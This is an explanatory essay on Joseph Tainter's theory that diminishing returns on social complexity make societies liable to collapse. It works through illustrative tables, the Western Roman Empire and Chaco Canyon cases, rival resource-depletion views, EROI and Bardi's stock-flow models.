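# Diminishing returns on complexity, societal collapse and existential risk

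## What is meant by complexity, collapse and existential risk

Diminishing returns on complexity is an explanation of why societies collapse. The archaeologist Joseph Tainter proposed it in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988) and applied it to the Western Roman Empire, the Classic Maya and the Chaco Canyon society of the American Southwest. According to the theory, societies deal with their problems by adding institutions, specialists and rules. Over time these additions take more resources and achieve less, and a society that keeps maintaining them runs short of what it needs to survive a crisis. Can a society become liable to collapse in this way, and could the whole industrial world collapse like this at once?

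Archaeologists, economists and researchers on catastrophic risk do not always mean the same kind of event when they write about collapse.

### Complexity

For Tainter, complexity covers the size of a society, the number and distinctness of its parts, the variety of its specialised roles, and the means of organising these into a working whole. Complexity is a matter of degree. A band of hunter-gatherers has at most a few dozen kinds of social position. Modern European censuses list 10,000 to 20,000 occupations, and an industrial society may contain more than a million kinds of social position in all.

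Complexity requires organisation as well as many parts. A later article, *Social complexity and sustainability* (Tainter, 2006), describes it as differentiation in structure and behaviour together with organisation, meaning constraints on what people do. A hospital with forty kinds of specialist but no records, rota or admissions desk would have differentiation but little organisation. Every addition to either takes energy, labour, money or time to set up, maintain and eventually replace, and this is the aspect of complexity that matters most to the argument. Before fossil fuels, more complexity generally meant that people worked harder.

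There is no single measure of a society's complexity. Tainter separates inequality (ranking, or unequal access to resources) from heterogeneity (how many distinct parts a society has and how its people are spread among them), and the two can move in opposite directions. Early civilisations tended to start with high inequality and low heterogeneity, then inequality fell as heterogeneity grew. Anyone claiming that a society has lost complexity therefore needs to specify which kind.

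Systems theorists use the word differently. They call a system complex when its behaviour arises from interactions among its parts and nobody can predict it from the parts alone. By that standard, a jet engine is only complicated, despite its many components. An industrial economy is complex in both senses, but only complexity in Tainter's sense takes resources to maintain.

### Average and marginal return

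Suppose a farmer has one field and can take on up to six workers, each of whom eats ten sacks of grain a year. The figures below are invented, but the pattern is typical.

| Workers | Total harvest (sacks) | Average per worker | Added by the last worker | Left after feeding the workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| 2 | 36 | 18 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 48 | 16 | 12 | 18 |
| 4 | 56 | 14 | 8 | 16 |
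| 5 | 60 | 12 | 4 | 10 |
| 6 | 60 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The field stays the same size as workers are added. The first worker ploughs and sows, without which there would be no crop, while the fifth weeds ground that somebody has already weeded. The average return is the whole harvest divided by the number of workers, and the marginal return is the amount one more worker adds to the harvest. If B is the total benefit and C the amount invested, the average return is B/C and the marginal return is ΔB/ΔC, the change in benefit divided by the change in investment.

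The total harvest can keep rising while the marginal return falls, as it does here until the fifth worker arrives. But the average harvest per worker is a late sign of a shrinking surplus. With four workers, the average is fourteen sacks, well above the ten that each of them eats. Yet the farm's surplus has already begun to shrink, because the fourth worker added only eight sacks.

Real farms show the same gap between average and marginal returns. Between 1850 and 1910, American dairy farmers extended milking into the winter, improved their feed and took on stricter sanitary work. In the figures Tainter reproduces, a cow's yearly yield rose from 2,371 to 3,570 pounds of milk, while the yearly labour per cow rose from 77 to 141 hours. The average return fell from about 31 pounds an hour to about 25. The marginal return was lower still, at roughly 19 pounds an hour (1,199 extra pounds for about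 64 extra hours).

The two measures are easy to confuse. Tainter also reports that in northern Greece, labour at about 200 hours per hectare a year was about fifteen times as productive as labour at 2,000 hours. This must be a marginal figure. If average productivity had fallen fifteenfold, ten times the work would have produced only two-thirds of the crop, but Tainter reports that the farmer who works more harvests more.

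Applying the idea to governments takes some care, and Tainter concedes that the analogy with manufacturing is inexact. The benefits of a court system include quarrels that never turned violent, which are harder to measure than a field's output. Much spending on complexity also goes to keeping things as they were, so when it succeeds, nothing visibly changes. Whether the return on such spending has fallen depends heavily on how benefit is measured. The table also assumes that the farmer's methods stay the same, though a better plough could raise the output in every row.

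### Collapse

Steel, Belotti and colleagues, in *A Dynamic Collapse Concept for Climate Change*, find no consensus on how to understand collapse. Tainter defines it politically, as "a rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity". "Established" means that the society had been at that level, or developing towards it, for more than one or two generations. Tainter therefore calls the break-up of Charlemagne's Carolingian Empire an unsuccessful attempt at empire building rather than a collapse. "Rapid" means within a few decades. Slower or smaller losses count as weakness or decline.

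After a collapse in this sense, there is less specialisation, central control, trade and exchange of information, and each government controls a smaller territory. Population often falls too, but the definition doesn't require deaths, and many people may go on living in smaller units. Tainter borrows from the social scientist Herbert Simon the idea of a "nearly decomposable" system, one whose components could stand on their own and perhaps once did. For example, an empire that absorbed self-sufficient villages can break up into villages again. It is unclear how far this applies to a modern city, which grows almost none of its own food.

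In the popular book *Collapse* (2005), the geographer Jared Diamond defined the word more widely, as a drastic decrease in population "and/or" in political, economic or social complexity, over a considerable area and for an extended time. Tainter (2006), in *Archaeology of Overshoot and Collapse*, quotes this definition and remarks that it gives priority to population. Under this definition, a large enough loss of people is a collapse whatever happens to institutions. Diamond's cases include Pitcairn and Henderson, two small, remote Pacific islands where settlement failed. Tainter does not regard these as collapses. The islands lacked critical resources and nobody could live there for long without outside supplies, so Tainter considers their fate no more instructive than that of astronauts on a space station after the resupply flights stop.

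Researchers on catastrophic risk study future risks to the world as a whole. One definition in their literature describes global collapse as a rapid shift of the global system into a state where it can no longer provide for most people's material subsistence. Under this definition, a loss of ministries or occupations is not in itself collapse. Steel, Giang and Mintz-Woo, in *What is societal collapse and why does it matter?*, define the collapse of a single society similarly, as the loss of its collective capacity to meet the basic needs of the majority. They want a definition that explains why collapse is bad, and they doubt that the flattening of a hierarchy is bad in itself.

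Their examples show how differently the definitions can classify the same event. If collapse is the break-up of a governing structure, the colonial empires collapsed in the middle of the twentieth century, though most people would celebrate that. Under the basic-needs test, the break-up was a collapse only if it left most people without food, water or security. Even on Tainter's definition the case is arguable, because the new states built ministries and armies of their own. All sides agree that the Classic Maya class of divine kings had greatly diminished by the end of the period, between 900 and 1000 CE. That loss of political structure is central for Tainter, but for Steel and colleagues the answer depends on whether the missing population died of hunger, disease and war or moved away in search of something better.

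Tuvalu, a Pacific state on low-lying coral islands, may be a future case. In 2023 it amended its constitution to declare that it would continue to exist even if climate change took its territory. An empty Tuvalu would look much like Diamond's Henderson Island. But if other countries admitted its people and recognised its government, their basic needs might still be met, in which case Steel and colleagues would not call this a collapse.

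The forward-looking definition can also count an event as a collapse before Tainter's does. For example, a volcanic eruption that darkened the sky for several years might starve a large part of the world while governments kept working, at least at first.

So evidence that ancient states lost their complexity does not show that most of their people died, let alone that most people would die if the same thing happened now. From here on, "collapse" on its own has Tainter's meaning, since his argument is the subject here. Mass death is a possible consequence of collapse and needs separate evidence.

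### Global and existential catastrophe

A global catastrophe is a loss of life and well-being on a global scale. Researchers often set the threshold at the death of at least 10% of humanity, which today would be more than 800 million people. The fall of the Western Roman Empire was a collapse by almost any definition, but it was far from a global catastrophe in this sense because most of humanity lived outside the empire.

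An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent destruction of most of humanity's long-term potential, and existential risk is the chance of such an event. Such a catastrophe is defined by its permanence rather than by the number of deaths. If the industrial food system failed and half the world's people died, that would be a global catastrophe, but it would be existential only if the survivors also died out or their descendants could never rebuild. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might qualify even if it killed far fewer people.

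Falling returns therefore pose an existential risk only if they lead to collapse, the collapse spreads across the world, it kills people on a vast scale or cripples civilisation, and the damage is permanent. Tainter's ancient cases bear mainly on the first of these conditions.

### Hazard and vulnerability

A hazard is an event or process that threatens harm, such as a drought, an invasion or an asteroid. Vulnerability is the property of a system that determines how much harm follows. On the farm, the same blight can cause hunger with five workers but not with three, even though five produce a bigger harvest. If blight destroys a quarter of the crop, the farmer with three workers loses 12 of 48 sacks, and the remaining 36 feed everyone with six to spare. With five workers, the farmer loses 15 of 60 sacks, and the remaining 45 are five too few.

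Early work on catastrophic risk consisted largely of lists of hazards: asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, advanced AI. Risk meant nearly the same thing as hazard, and the main task was to estimate how likely each event was. The complexity argument concerns the condition of the society that is struck, whatever the hazard. It implies that a society with falling returns on complexity may succumb to a shock it would once have survived.

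The modeller Sabin Roman (2023), in *Theories and Models*, gives a historical reason for looking at vulnerability. The Minoans had survived earlier earthquakes, and Rome had fought off earlier attacks on its frontier. Blaming only the last earthquake or invasion does not explain why the earlier ones did not cause collapse. This is a good objection, but earthquakes and invasions differ in size, and the last one may simply have been the worst. To show that vulnerability had grown, a historian needs evidence that the society had weakened, or that it had earlier withstood a shock of similar force.

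Hazard and vulnerability are also harder to separate in the modern world than on the farm. Unlike asteroids, nuclear weapons and climate change are products of the industrial societies they threaten. Growth in technology and organisation can protect people from one danger while creating another.

### Five views and four questions

Tainter holds that falling marginal returns drain a society's reserves and make its complexity less worth keeping, until a crisis or a withdrawal of support brings it down. Writers on resource limits regard the depletion of the soils, forests and fuels that sustain institutions as the real cause. Theorists of systemic risk, the risk that the failure of one part disables the whole, attribute the danger to close connections between the parts, regardless of the resources those parts require. Another view is that inequality and coercion wear states down, as elites take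 more and the population has less reason to defend the system. Others disagree with all of these accounts and hold that innovation and adaptation keep offsetting the decline in returns, so that complexity can remain worth maintaining.

Researchers disagree about whether the returns to complexity are falling in industrial societies and, if they are, whether sudden collapse or only slow decline follows. They also disagree about whether a closely connected world absorbs shocks or spreads them, and whether a global collapse would be an existential catastrophe or a disaster from which humanity could recover.

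## Tainter's argument that falling returns make societies liable to collapse

Tainter got the idea for his theory from ecology. He recalled in an interview with the podcast The Great Simplification that in 1983 he was reading ecologists who explained animals' foraging by comparing the costs and benefits of different strategies. An animal that has eaten the easily reached berries on a bush gets less food for each further minute it spends there. Tainter realised that similar reasoning might explain why societies collapse.

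### From problems to falling returns

Tainter's argument has four premises: societies are problem-solving organisations, they need energy to keep running, greater complexity requires more resources per person, and investment in complexity often reaches a point of declining marginal returns.

The problems are whatever threatens a society's stability or supplies, such as poor harvests, population growth, raids or unrest. Governments typically add something in response, such as an office, a garrison or a canal. Tainter does not assume that governments act for the common good. Some archaeologists think states arose to meet everyone's needs, and others think they arose to protect the rich, but on either view somebody pays for the institutions and expects a result.

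Tainter also does not assume that people like complexity. In the 2006 article, he cites the anthropologist Richard Lee, who found that the !Kung of the Kalahari Desert spent only two and a half days a week getting food. They could have produced more with a little extra effort, but they preferred leisure. If people avoid extra work when they can, they must have had a pressing reason to take on the work of supporting a state.

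One addition to a society's complexity tends to require others. A canal needs officials to share out the water and soldiers to guard it. The officials and soldiers need grain, which means more farming and perhaps another canal.

People first try the solutions that take the least labor and resources, as far as they can tell which those are, so later problems require solutions that take more. Tainter gives the example of a population whose food supply falls below about 2,000 calories per person a day. An irrigation system, with a hierarchy to run it, may restore the old level. But the same amount of food now takes more labor and resources, because these people once fed themselves without a hierarchy.

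Whether the return has fallen in this example depends on the comparison. The hierarchy has brought no gain over the past, but a very large one over the famine it prevented. Tainter mostly compares with the past, which is reasonable for judging how much a society has in reserve, because people who work harder for the same food have less to spare. But this comparison does not show that they would do better without the hierarchy, since the old way of life may no longer feed them.

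Costs also build up because societies rarely drop old solutions. Tainter describes how tax rules lead lobbyists to look for loopholes, which regulators then close with more rules, and each side hires more specialists. The returns on public handouts can also fall. The first free grain that a Roman ruler handed out may have won him some loyalty, but the crowd soon expected it, and after that the same spending only prevented riots.

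### Thin reserves and lost support

Falling returns can make a society collapse by draining its reserves. Every large society has some trouble somewhere, such as a local crop failure or a border skirmish, and it can plan for trouble that recurs. But to survive a great drought or invasion, it needs stored wealth or the capacity to produce more than usual, and as returns fall, running costs use up both. The government then has to pay for the next emergency out of its current budget, and even if it succeeds, it has less left for the one after. Tainter (2014), in *Complexity, problem-solving, sustainability and resilience*, argues more generally that resilient societies must keep some problem-solving capacity in reserve.

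Tainter concludes that collapse may then be only a matter of time, because a large enough shock will eventually come. But this is true of any society with finite reserves. Falling returns shorten the expected time to collapse, but the theory gives no estimate of how much.

Falling returns can also make a government lose support. Taxes rise while the roads, canals and frontier defences they fund get worse, and villages, merchants and nobles begin to think they would do better on their own. Peasants seldom win a revolt without allies from other classes, but they can weaken a state by not caring whether it survives. The government must then spend more on persuasion or force. Tainter thinks people are more likely to turn against a state when they get less and less for what they pay. Heavy taxation alone does not explain the loss of support, in his view, since Maya peasants put up with heavy demands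 for centuries.

### Three thresholds on one curve

A society with diminishing returns can be healthy or failing, depending on how far the returns have fallen. Suppose, as an invented example, that a society with complexity C gets a yearly benefit of B = 20C − C². Each unit of complexity costs 4 a year, so the total cost is 4C. The marginal return is the slope of the benefit curve, 20 − 2C, and the surplus is the benefit minus the total cost.

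| Complexity (C) | Total benefit | Marginal return | Total cost | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36 | 16 | 8 | 28 |
| 6 | 84 | 8 | 24 | 60 |
| 8 | 96 | 4 | 32 | 64 |
| 10 | 100 | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| 12 | 96 | −4 | 48 | 48 |
| 14 | 84 | −8 | 56 | 28 |
| 16 | 64 | −12 | 64 | 0 |

The marginal return falls from the start, but up to C = 8 each increase in complexity still yields more than it requires, so the surplus grows.

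At C = 8 the marginal return drops to 4, the same as the marginal cost. Beyond this point, each addition brings more cost than benefit. Between C = 8 and C = 10 the total benefit rises by 4 while the cost rises by 8, so the surplus shrinks, even though someone looking only at benefits would still see progress.

Beyond C = 10, the total benefit falls. This could happen, for instance, if taxes became so heavy that farmers left their land. At C = 14 the society gets a benefit of 84, the same as at C = 6, but its cost is 56 instead of 24.

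Suppose a drought or war takes 40 from the society in a single year, and it has nothing stored. At C = 8 its surplus of 64 can cover the loss, but at C = 14 its surplus is only 28, which is not enough. The shock would also overwhelm the society at C = 2, where it has too little complexity. Tainter insists that complexity protects people up to a point.

Tainter's own curve differs slightly in that returns rise at first and begin to fall only partway up, after which, he writes, a society becomes "increasingly vulnerable to collapse". Taken literally, this puts the danger too early. While each addition still brings in more than it uses up, reserves can grow and nobody in the example would gain by giving up complexity. Both of Tainter's ways to collapse require a shrinking surplus, which here means going past C = 8. He uses the phrase "serious danger" only for a society that gets no more than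 it once got at a much lower level of complexity, as at C = 14.

Tainter argues that a society would not stop at its best level of complexity because new problems keep arriving, and people in a crowded country cannot solve them by moving away, as hunter-gatherers often can. If he is right, falling marginal returns are an early warning of collapse. But this assumes that each new problem pushes the society further along the same curve of returns, and that no invention raises the curve in the meantime.

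Elsewhere in the book, Tainter lists four conditions for historians to look for: level benefits with rising costs, rising benefits with costs rising faster, falling benefits with level costs, and falling benefits with rising costs. If "faster" means by a larger amount, the surplus shrinks in all four cases, so the list fits his argument better than the phrase "declining marginal returns" does.

Later summaries of Tainter's theory disagree about the threshold for collapse. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* describes collapse as "a response to declining marginal returns on investment in complexity", which in the example would apply from the first unit. *How Civilizations Fall*, an essay that proposes a rival theory, says that in Tainter's theory societies break down when marginal returns turn negative, which in the example happens only after C = 10. It adds that people would then gain by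 reducing complexity, though in the example they would already gain after C = 8. An article on the website Resilience places the danger at the point where a society needs all its resources just to maintain itself, which is C = 16 in the example.

Tainter's own wording also varies. In a caption in the 2006 article, he describes the point corresponding to C = 14 as the one where "the costs of complexity exceed the benefits". But in the example, the total benefit at that point is still 84 and the total cost is 56, and only the latest additions cost more than they bring. He is more careful in the 1988 book, where he describes the same point as one where benefits have fallen back to an earlier level.

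A finding that some activity yields less per unit of effort than it used to is not enough to show that a society is in danger. A researcher also needs to know how many resources the latest additions use and whether the surplus is shrinking.

### The Western Roman Empire

Tainter's best-documented case is the Western Roman Empire. The late Roman Republic profited greatly from war. In 167 BCE the Romans seized the treasury of Macedonia and could stop taxing themselves. The annexation of Pergamon, in what is now western Turkey, raised the state budget from 100 million to 200 million sesterces in 130 BCE, and Pompey raised it to 340 million after conquering Syria in 63 BCE. Julius Caesar took so much gold from Gaul that its value fell 36%. Conquests like these gave Rome what other countries' fields and workers had produced, so Tainter counts them as an energy subsidy, a new or larger energy supply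 that supports complexity a society could not otherwise sustain.

But Rome could plunder a conquered province only once, and then had to pay for governors and garrisons for centuries. Rome also ran out of good targets. Persia was too strong to conquer, and Germany was too poor to be worth the effort. Inland provinces were hard to supply, because hauling grain 120 kilometres by road cost more than shipping it the length of the Mediterranean. Augustus, who ruled from 27 BCE to 14 CE, largely ended the expansion. Later emperors added Britain and Dacia (roughly modern Romania), which probably never covered their costs.

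From then on the empire lived mainly off each year's harvest. Tax rates seldom changed and the government rarely borrowed, so an emperor who needed money quickly had few options. One was to put less silver in the coins. Nero began doing this to the main silver coin, the denarius, in 64 CE. In his 2006 article, Tainter says the first cut was from 98% to 93% silver. His 1988 book gives the average silver content for each reign, and some of these figures appear here beside a legionary's yearly pay.

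| Emperor | Reign (CE) | Average silver in the denarius | Legionary's yearly pay (denarii) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nero | 54–68 | 91.8% | 225 |
| Vespasian | 69–79 | 84.9% | 225 |
| Trajan | 98–117 | 85.4% | 300 |
| Marcus Aurelius | 161–180 | 76.2% | 300 |
| Commodus | 180–192 | 72.2% | 300 |
| Septimius Severus | 193–211 | 58.3% | 400 |

Tainter argues that debasing the coinage let emperors pay for a crisis immediately and pass the cost to future taxpayers through inflation. By 235 a legionary's pay had reached 750 denarii. By the 260s a newer coin with a face value of two denarii contained less than 5% silver. Wheat that had cost half a denarius in the second century had a legal maximum price of 100 denarii in 301, which Tainter thinks was probably still too low.

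One objection is that the mines of Spain, a major source of Rome's silver, were running out, so emperors might have had to put less silver in each coin whatever the army cost. Some of Tainter's figures fit this explanation. Over the 150 years before 301, the price of gold rose 45 times in denarii and the price of silver 86 times, so silver nearly doubled in value against gold, as it would if it had become scarce. But a silver shortage does not explain why the army grew from 25 legions under Augustus to 33 under the Severan emperors, or why soldiers' pay more than tripled (though part of the increase only made up for the debased coins). And when money became almost worthless, the government collected supplies and forced labour instead, and its demands kept rising. The silver figures are good evidence that the state was short of money, but they do not isolate the cause.

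The reign of Marcus Aurelius is better evidence for the argument about reserves. His predecessor, Antoninus Pius, left 675 million denarii in the treasury, roughly two years' revenue if income was still near its level in the 70s AD. Then a plague killed up to a quarter or a third of the people in some areas, and wars against Germanic tribes kept Marcus on campaign for much of his reign. He spent the surplus, auctioned imperial valuables, imposed new taxes and debased the coinage. The empire survived but had little left in reserve for another emergency.

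That came between 235 and 284, when invasions and civil wars almost destroyed the empire. Diocletian and Constantine, who reigned between 284 and 337, saved it by making the state much bigger. The army grew from just over 300,000 men before 235 to 400,000 when Diocletian took power, between 500,000 and 600,000 under him and Constantine, and 650,000 by the end of the fourth century. Diocletian divided the provinces into smaller ones and set up four imperial courts, and the bureaucracy may have doubled by the time he abdicated in 305. But Tainter estimates that the new civil administration cost only as much as two or three extra legions. Most of the extra money went on soldiers. The army had also become more specialised, with a mobile force and more cavalry, and a horse's fodder cost as much as a soldier's rations.

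Farmers paid for most of this. Diocletian's system imposed a flat tax on land and on the number of residents, regardless of the harvest. Villages had to cover the taxes of members who could not pay, and sometimes those of other villages. Farmers who owned their land owed about a third of their crop in tax. They could save nothing, so after a drought or a raid they had to borrow or starve. Many lost their farms to creditors and became tenants, who paid half their crop in rent. Under Valens (364–378), between a third and a half of the arable land in some provinces lay abandoned.

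Tainter blames taxes for the abandoned land, as people at the time did. Exhausted soil cannot be the general explanation, because farmers also abandoned land in Egypt, where the Nile renewed the soil every year. The provinces with the most abandoned land were also not always those that invaders had ravaged. If Tainter is right, the later empire had passed the equivalent of C = 10 in the example, the point after which further spending reduces the amount available to spend. But some of the evidence comes from people who were complaining about taxes and so were not neutral.

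The state also seems to have been losing support. In Gaul, rebel bands called the Bagaudae rose in the third century and again in the fourth. In 378, miners in the Balkans went over to the Visigoths together. Most people seem to have neither defended the state nor rebelled against it. The Western army dwindled until the government relied almost entirely on Germanic troops. When the government refused their demand for land in 476, the troops deposed the last emperor in Italy.

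Tainter also compares the shocks that Rome faced at different times, which helps to answer the suspicion that the last invasions were simply the worst. Rome survived terrible defeats by Hannibal in the late third century BCE, but the loss at Adrianople in 378 CE weakened it badly, even though that loss was smaller relative to the state's size and wealth. He adds that the invasions of the early fifth century were smaller than those that the emperors Claudius II and Probus had defeated in the late third century CE. Those victories are difficult for Tainter to explain, because by then the coinage was nearly worthless and the empire had been in crisis for more than thirty years, so on his account it should already have been very weak. He would say that the recovery used up land and people that the empire needed later, which is plausible but hard to check.

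No society that collapsed kept the records needed to plot its costs and benefits over time, and Tainter says that a quantitative test is impossible. Rome's costs are fairly well documented but its benefits are not, so the fall in marginal returns is inferred from rising costs and the lack of any visible gain.

### Collapse as economising

If people get little in return for supporting a complex society, they may gain when it collapses. Tainter calls collapse "a rational, economizing process that may well benefit much of the population". The Germanic kingdoms that replaced Roman rule in the West were smaller and cheaper to run, and he argues that they resisted later invaders better than the late empire had. North Africa grew more prosperous under the Vandals, then declined after the Eastern Empire reconquered it and brought back imperial taxes.

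The Chaco Canyon society provides a simpler example. Its communities, in a dry basin in what is now New Mexico, shared food through a network centred on the canyon. Places with good rain could supply those with drought, which works as insurance only if the members have different weather. Communities that joined later often duplicated the resources of existing members or lay in poorer areas, so each added less security, while the network's members were putting up more and more large buildings. Some communities on the more productive southern edge probably left first. A severe drought struck between 1134 and 1181, and although the Chacoans had survived earlier droughts, this time the system collapsed. Tainter points out that they could have carried water to their crops pot by pot, but this would have taken an absurd amount of effort, more than giving up the network and moving away.

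Collapse may not have been economical for everyone, however. When productive communities left, they took away food that poorer ones might have needed. The Maya are an even harder case for Tainter, because their southern lowlands lost most of their population. He replies that the timing of the loss is unclear, that some people may have moved elsewhere, and that a choice can save effort in the short term and still turn out badly. The last point weakens his claim considerably, because if a collapse that ends in mass death can count as economising, the word means only that people chose what seemed to take the least effort at the time.

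Tainter thinks the collapse of an industrial society would almost certainly cause "overwhelming loss of life". The ancient farmers he describes could gain from the loss of a government because they could still grow their own food, which most people today cannot do.

### Why a state among rivals does not collapse

Tainter adds that collapse can occur only in a power vacuum, where no competitor is strong enough to take over. He adds this condition because many states have declined for centuries without collapsing. The Byzantine and Ottoman empires gradually lost land and power, but whenever they weakened, a neighbour expanded and governed the territory itself, so taxes, officials and armies remained under new rulers.

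This is part of Tainter's explanation for why only half of the Roman Empire collapsed. The Eastern Empire was richer, and its northern frontier was less than half as long as the West's. It also bordered Persia, which would have taken any territory the East could no longer hold. No comparable state was in a position to take over the West.

The archaeologist Colin Renfrew used the term "peer polities" for neighbouring states of roughly equal power that trade, compete and fight with one another. None of them can safely simplify alone, because a rival may conquer a state that cuts its army to save money. Each therefore has to match its rivals' spending even when this brings no extra security. Tainter thinks the Maya cities were caught in this kind of competition. In his view, they collapsed within a few decades of one another because they were all becoming exhausted and no outside power was close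 and strong enough to absorb them. Europe since Charlemagne has had the same kind of rivalry without a general collapse. Its peasants could not escape the cost of the state by letting it fall, because another state would have replaced it, so they pressed for a share in government instead.

Tainter then applies this reasoning to the modern world, where complex states occupy almost all the habitable land. When a government can no longer support itself, one of three things can happen: a neighbour absorbs it, a great power or an international lender rescues it, or its own people bear the cost. A rescue passes the burden to the rest of the world. The major powers also keep matching one another's weapons and organisation, so their returns fall together. Tainter concludes, "Collapse, if and when it comes again, will this time be global."

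Tainter did not predict collapse in the near future. He thought the major powers could pay for falling returns "well into the future", and he was unsure whether industrial society as a whole had reached the point where returns decline. He also accepted that nuclear war could cause a collapse even if returns were not falling.

Tainter's argument that no state can collapse alone in a world full of other states assumes that some rival or lender will always want to take on a failed one. That assumption is open to doubt. His account of Rome shows that conquest stops being worthwhile when a territory costs more to hold than it yields, and a poor country in chaos may be such a territory. Somalia's central government fell in 1991, three years after the book appeared, and no neighbour annexed the country. So one state may be able to collapse alone.

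Also, rivals that prevent one another from collapsing alone would not necessarily all collapse together, since that would require them to become exhausted at about the same time. Tainter himself says that competition between peers can instead end with one state conquering the rest, as happened when Qin unified China. His historical cases give much more support to the idea that rivalry keeps costs high than to the claim that a worldwide collapse must follow.

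### A new supply of energy

Tainter argues that the modern world needs a new energy subsidy. Ancient states got theirs mostly from conquest, and industrial societies from fossil fuels and nuclear power. Since no unclaimed territory is left to conquer, he argues that governments should make research into a more abundant source of energy one of their highest priorities, even if living standards suffer for a while. Competition between states gives them some time, because it stops them from abandoning complexity before they find the new source.

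Tainter rejects the suggestion that a country should choose to shrink its economy. Economic strength supports military strength, so a country that did this alone would in effect be disarming unilaterally.

More energy would make falling returns easier to sustain, though, as Tainter acknowledges, it would not necessarily stop the fall. In the invented example, suppose that a new fuel halves the cost of complexity from 4 to 2 per unit. With the benefit curve unchanged, the point at which additions cost more than they bring moves only from C = 8 to C = 9. But the surplus at C = 14 doubles from 28 to 56, enough to survive a shock of 40. If the society then uses the new fuel to expand to C = 16, its surplus falls to 32, and the same shock would overwhelm it again. How long a subsidy in Tainter's sense delays collapse therefore depends on how the society uses it.

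His view of the alternatives changed over the years. Tainter (1995), in *Sustainability of Complex Societies*, adds that people need historical knowledge of where their own society stands in the growth of complexity, as well as more energy for solving problems. Tainter (1996), in *Complexity, problem solving, and sustainable societies*, argues that problem-solving systems eventually either need increasing energy subsidies or collapse. By 2006 he had added deliberate simplification as a third outcome, with the Byzantine Empire as his example, though he considered it extremely rare.

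## The view that resource depletion is the underlying cause

Tainter argued that industrial societies need a new supply of energy because their complexity keeps getting harder to support. Biophysical economists, who study economies as physical systems that run on energy and materials, see falling returns on complexity as a symptom of resource depletion. In their view, a society becomes complex because it has found a rich resource, and it loses that complexity as the resource runs down. People extract the easiest ore and oil and farm the best land first. Later they have to dig deeper or plough poorer ground for the same yield, which leaves less to support officials, soldiers and other specialists.

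The chemist Ugo Bardi is a leading advocate of this view. In *Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse*, Bardi, Falsini and Perissi (2018) cite Douglas Reynolds's explanation that the Soviet Union fell because oil became more expensive to produce and the damage spread through the whole economy. They are also surprised that Tainter's 1988 book never mentions the depletion of Rome's silver and gold mines in Spain.

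The best-known work in this tradition is *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which used a computer model called World3 to simulate the world's population, industry, food, resources and pollution. When past trends continued in the simulation, mines and wells took a growing share of investment until industry could not replace its worn-out machinery, and then output and population fell. The team published updates in 1992 and 2004. *Recalibration of Limits to Growth* (2023), by other researchers, refitted the model to newer data, and the projections still ended in decline. But the refitting kept the model's basic structure, so the result is a weak test of whether substitutes can keep pace with depletion.

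### The energy left for society

The ecologist Charles Hall and his colleagues measure depletion with the energy return on investment (EROI), which is the energy delivered to society divided by the energy spent to get and deliver it. If an oil company uses one barrel's worth of energy to deliver ten barrels, the EROI is 10. One of those ten barrels has to go into producing the next ten, so nine are left for everything else. In general, the share left over is 1 − 1/EROI.

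| EROI | Share left for society | Share needed to produce more energy | Total output needed to leave 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98% | 2% | 102 |
| 10 | 90% | 10% | 111 |
| 5 | 80% | 20% | 125 |
| 3 | 67% | 33% | 150 |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 200 |

A fall in EROI from 50 to 10 reduces the share of total energy output left for society by only 8 percentage points, while a fall from 3 to 2 reduces it by 17. Biophysical writers call this the net energy cliff. A society could lose most of its original EROI with little effect, and a small further loss could then cause a severe shortage.

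However, the cliff appears only if EROI falls by equal steps. If the energy needed to produce each barrel instead rises by the same amount every decade, the share left for society also falls by equal steps, with no sudden drop. The formula alone is therefore not evidence that a collapse would be fast. It also gives only the share of energy left for society, not the amount. A society that produces 125 units at an EROI of 5 has slightly more energy to spend than one that produces 100 units at an EROI of 50.

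Nobody has firmly established the minimum EROI a complex society needs. The physicist Hans Peter Beck (2026), in *Photovoltaics beyond the panel*, draws on earlier studies to classify a society with an EROI of 7 to 10 as industrial but fragile, and one at 3 to 7 as simple, with little specialisation. Lloyd-Hurwitz, Khandoker and Reedman (2025), in *A system-wide Energy Return on Investment (EROI) approach to Australia’s renewables transition*, say that estimates of the minimum usually range from 3 to 10, and call the idea of a minimum poorly quantified.

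The ratio also depends on what analysts count as an investment. Oil and gas producers burn some of their own gas to run pumps. Most analysts treat this as energy invested, but *What Do EROIs Measure?* (Norway and Cavalié, 2026) argues that it is a production loss, because the gas never reached society. For American oil and gas in 2007, the usual method gives an EROI of about 11 and the paper's method gives 15 to 24. The share left for society changes only from 91% to between 93% and 96%. These figures leave out many wider energy inputs, such as the energy that supports the industry's workers, and including them lowers the EROI. A similar disagreement would matter much more near the bottom of the table, because an EROI of 3 leaves 67% for society, while an EROI of 6 leaves 83%.

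### Bardi's model

In *Tainter's Law*, a 2011 post on the blog Our Finite World, Bardi wondered what physical process could generate Tainter's curve of rising and then falling benefits. The 2018 paper addresses this question by modeling society as a food chain in which each level lives off the one above.

The simplest version has two stocks, resources and the economy. The economy turns resources into capital, and capital wears out and becomes waste. Each flow is proportional to the stocks it connects, so a bigger economy extracts faster, and richer resources are easier to extract. If R is the resource stock, E is the economy, and a and b are constants, then in each period:

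- resources change by −aRE
- the economy changes by aRE − bE

The economy grows while R is above b/a and shrinks once R falls below it. The run starts with 1 unit of resources and 0.01 units of economy. Extraction rises and falls in a symmetrical bell shape, like the Hubbert curve that geologists use to describe the output of an oil region.

The four-stock version adds pollution and bureaucracy, which stands for every group that does not produce goods, including the army, the nobility and the priesthood. Resources become economic capital, some of the capital becomes bureaucracy, and all of it eventually becomes pollution. Resources start at 1, capital at 0.1, bureaucracy at 0.01 and pollution at 0.001. The constants are 0.38 for production, 0.15 for capital wearing out, 0.3 for creating bureaucracy and 0.5 for its decay. Bureaucracy also helps production a little, as a legal system might.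 It multiplies production by one plus the size of the bureaucracy, which adds just 1% at the start.

In most runs of the larger model, decline is faster than growth. Bardi calls this the Seneca effect, after the Roman philosopher who observed the same pattern. During the growth phase, new resources more than replace the capital that wears out or goes to the bureaucracy. Later, those losses continue while the inflow of resources dwindles, so the economy shrinks.

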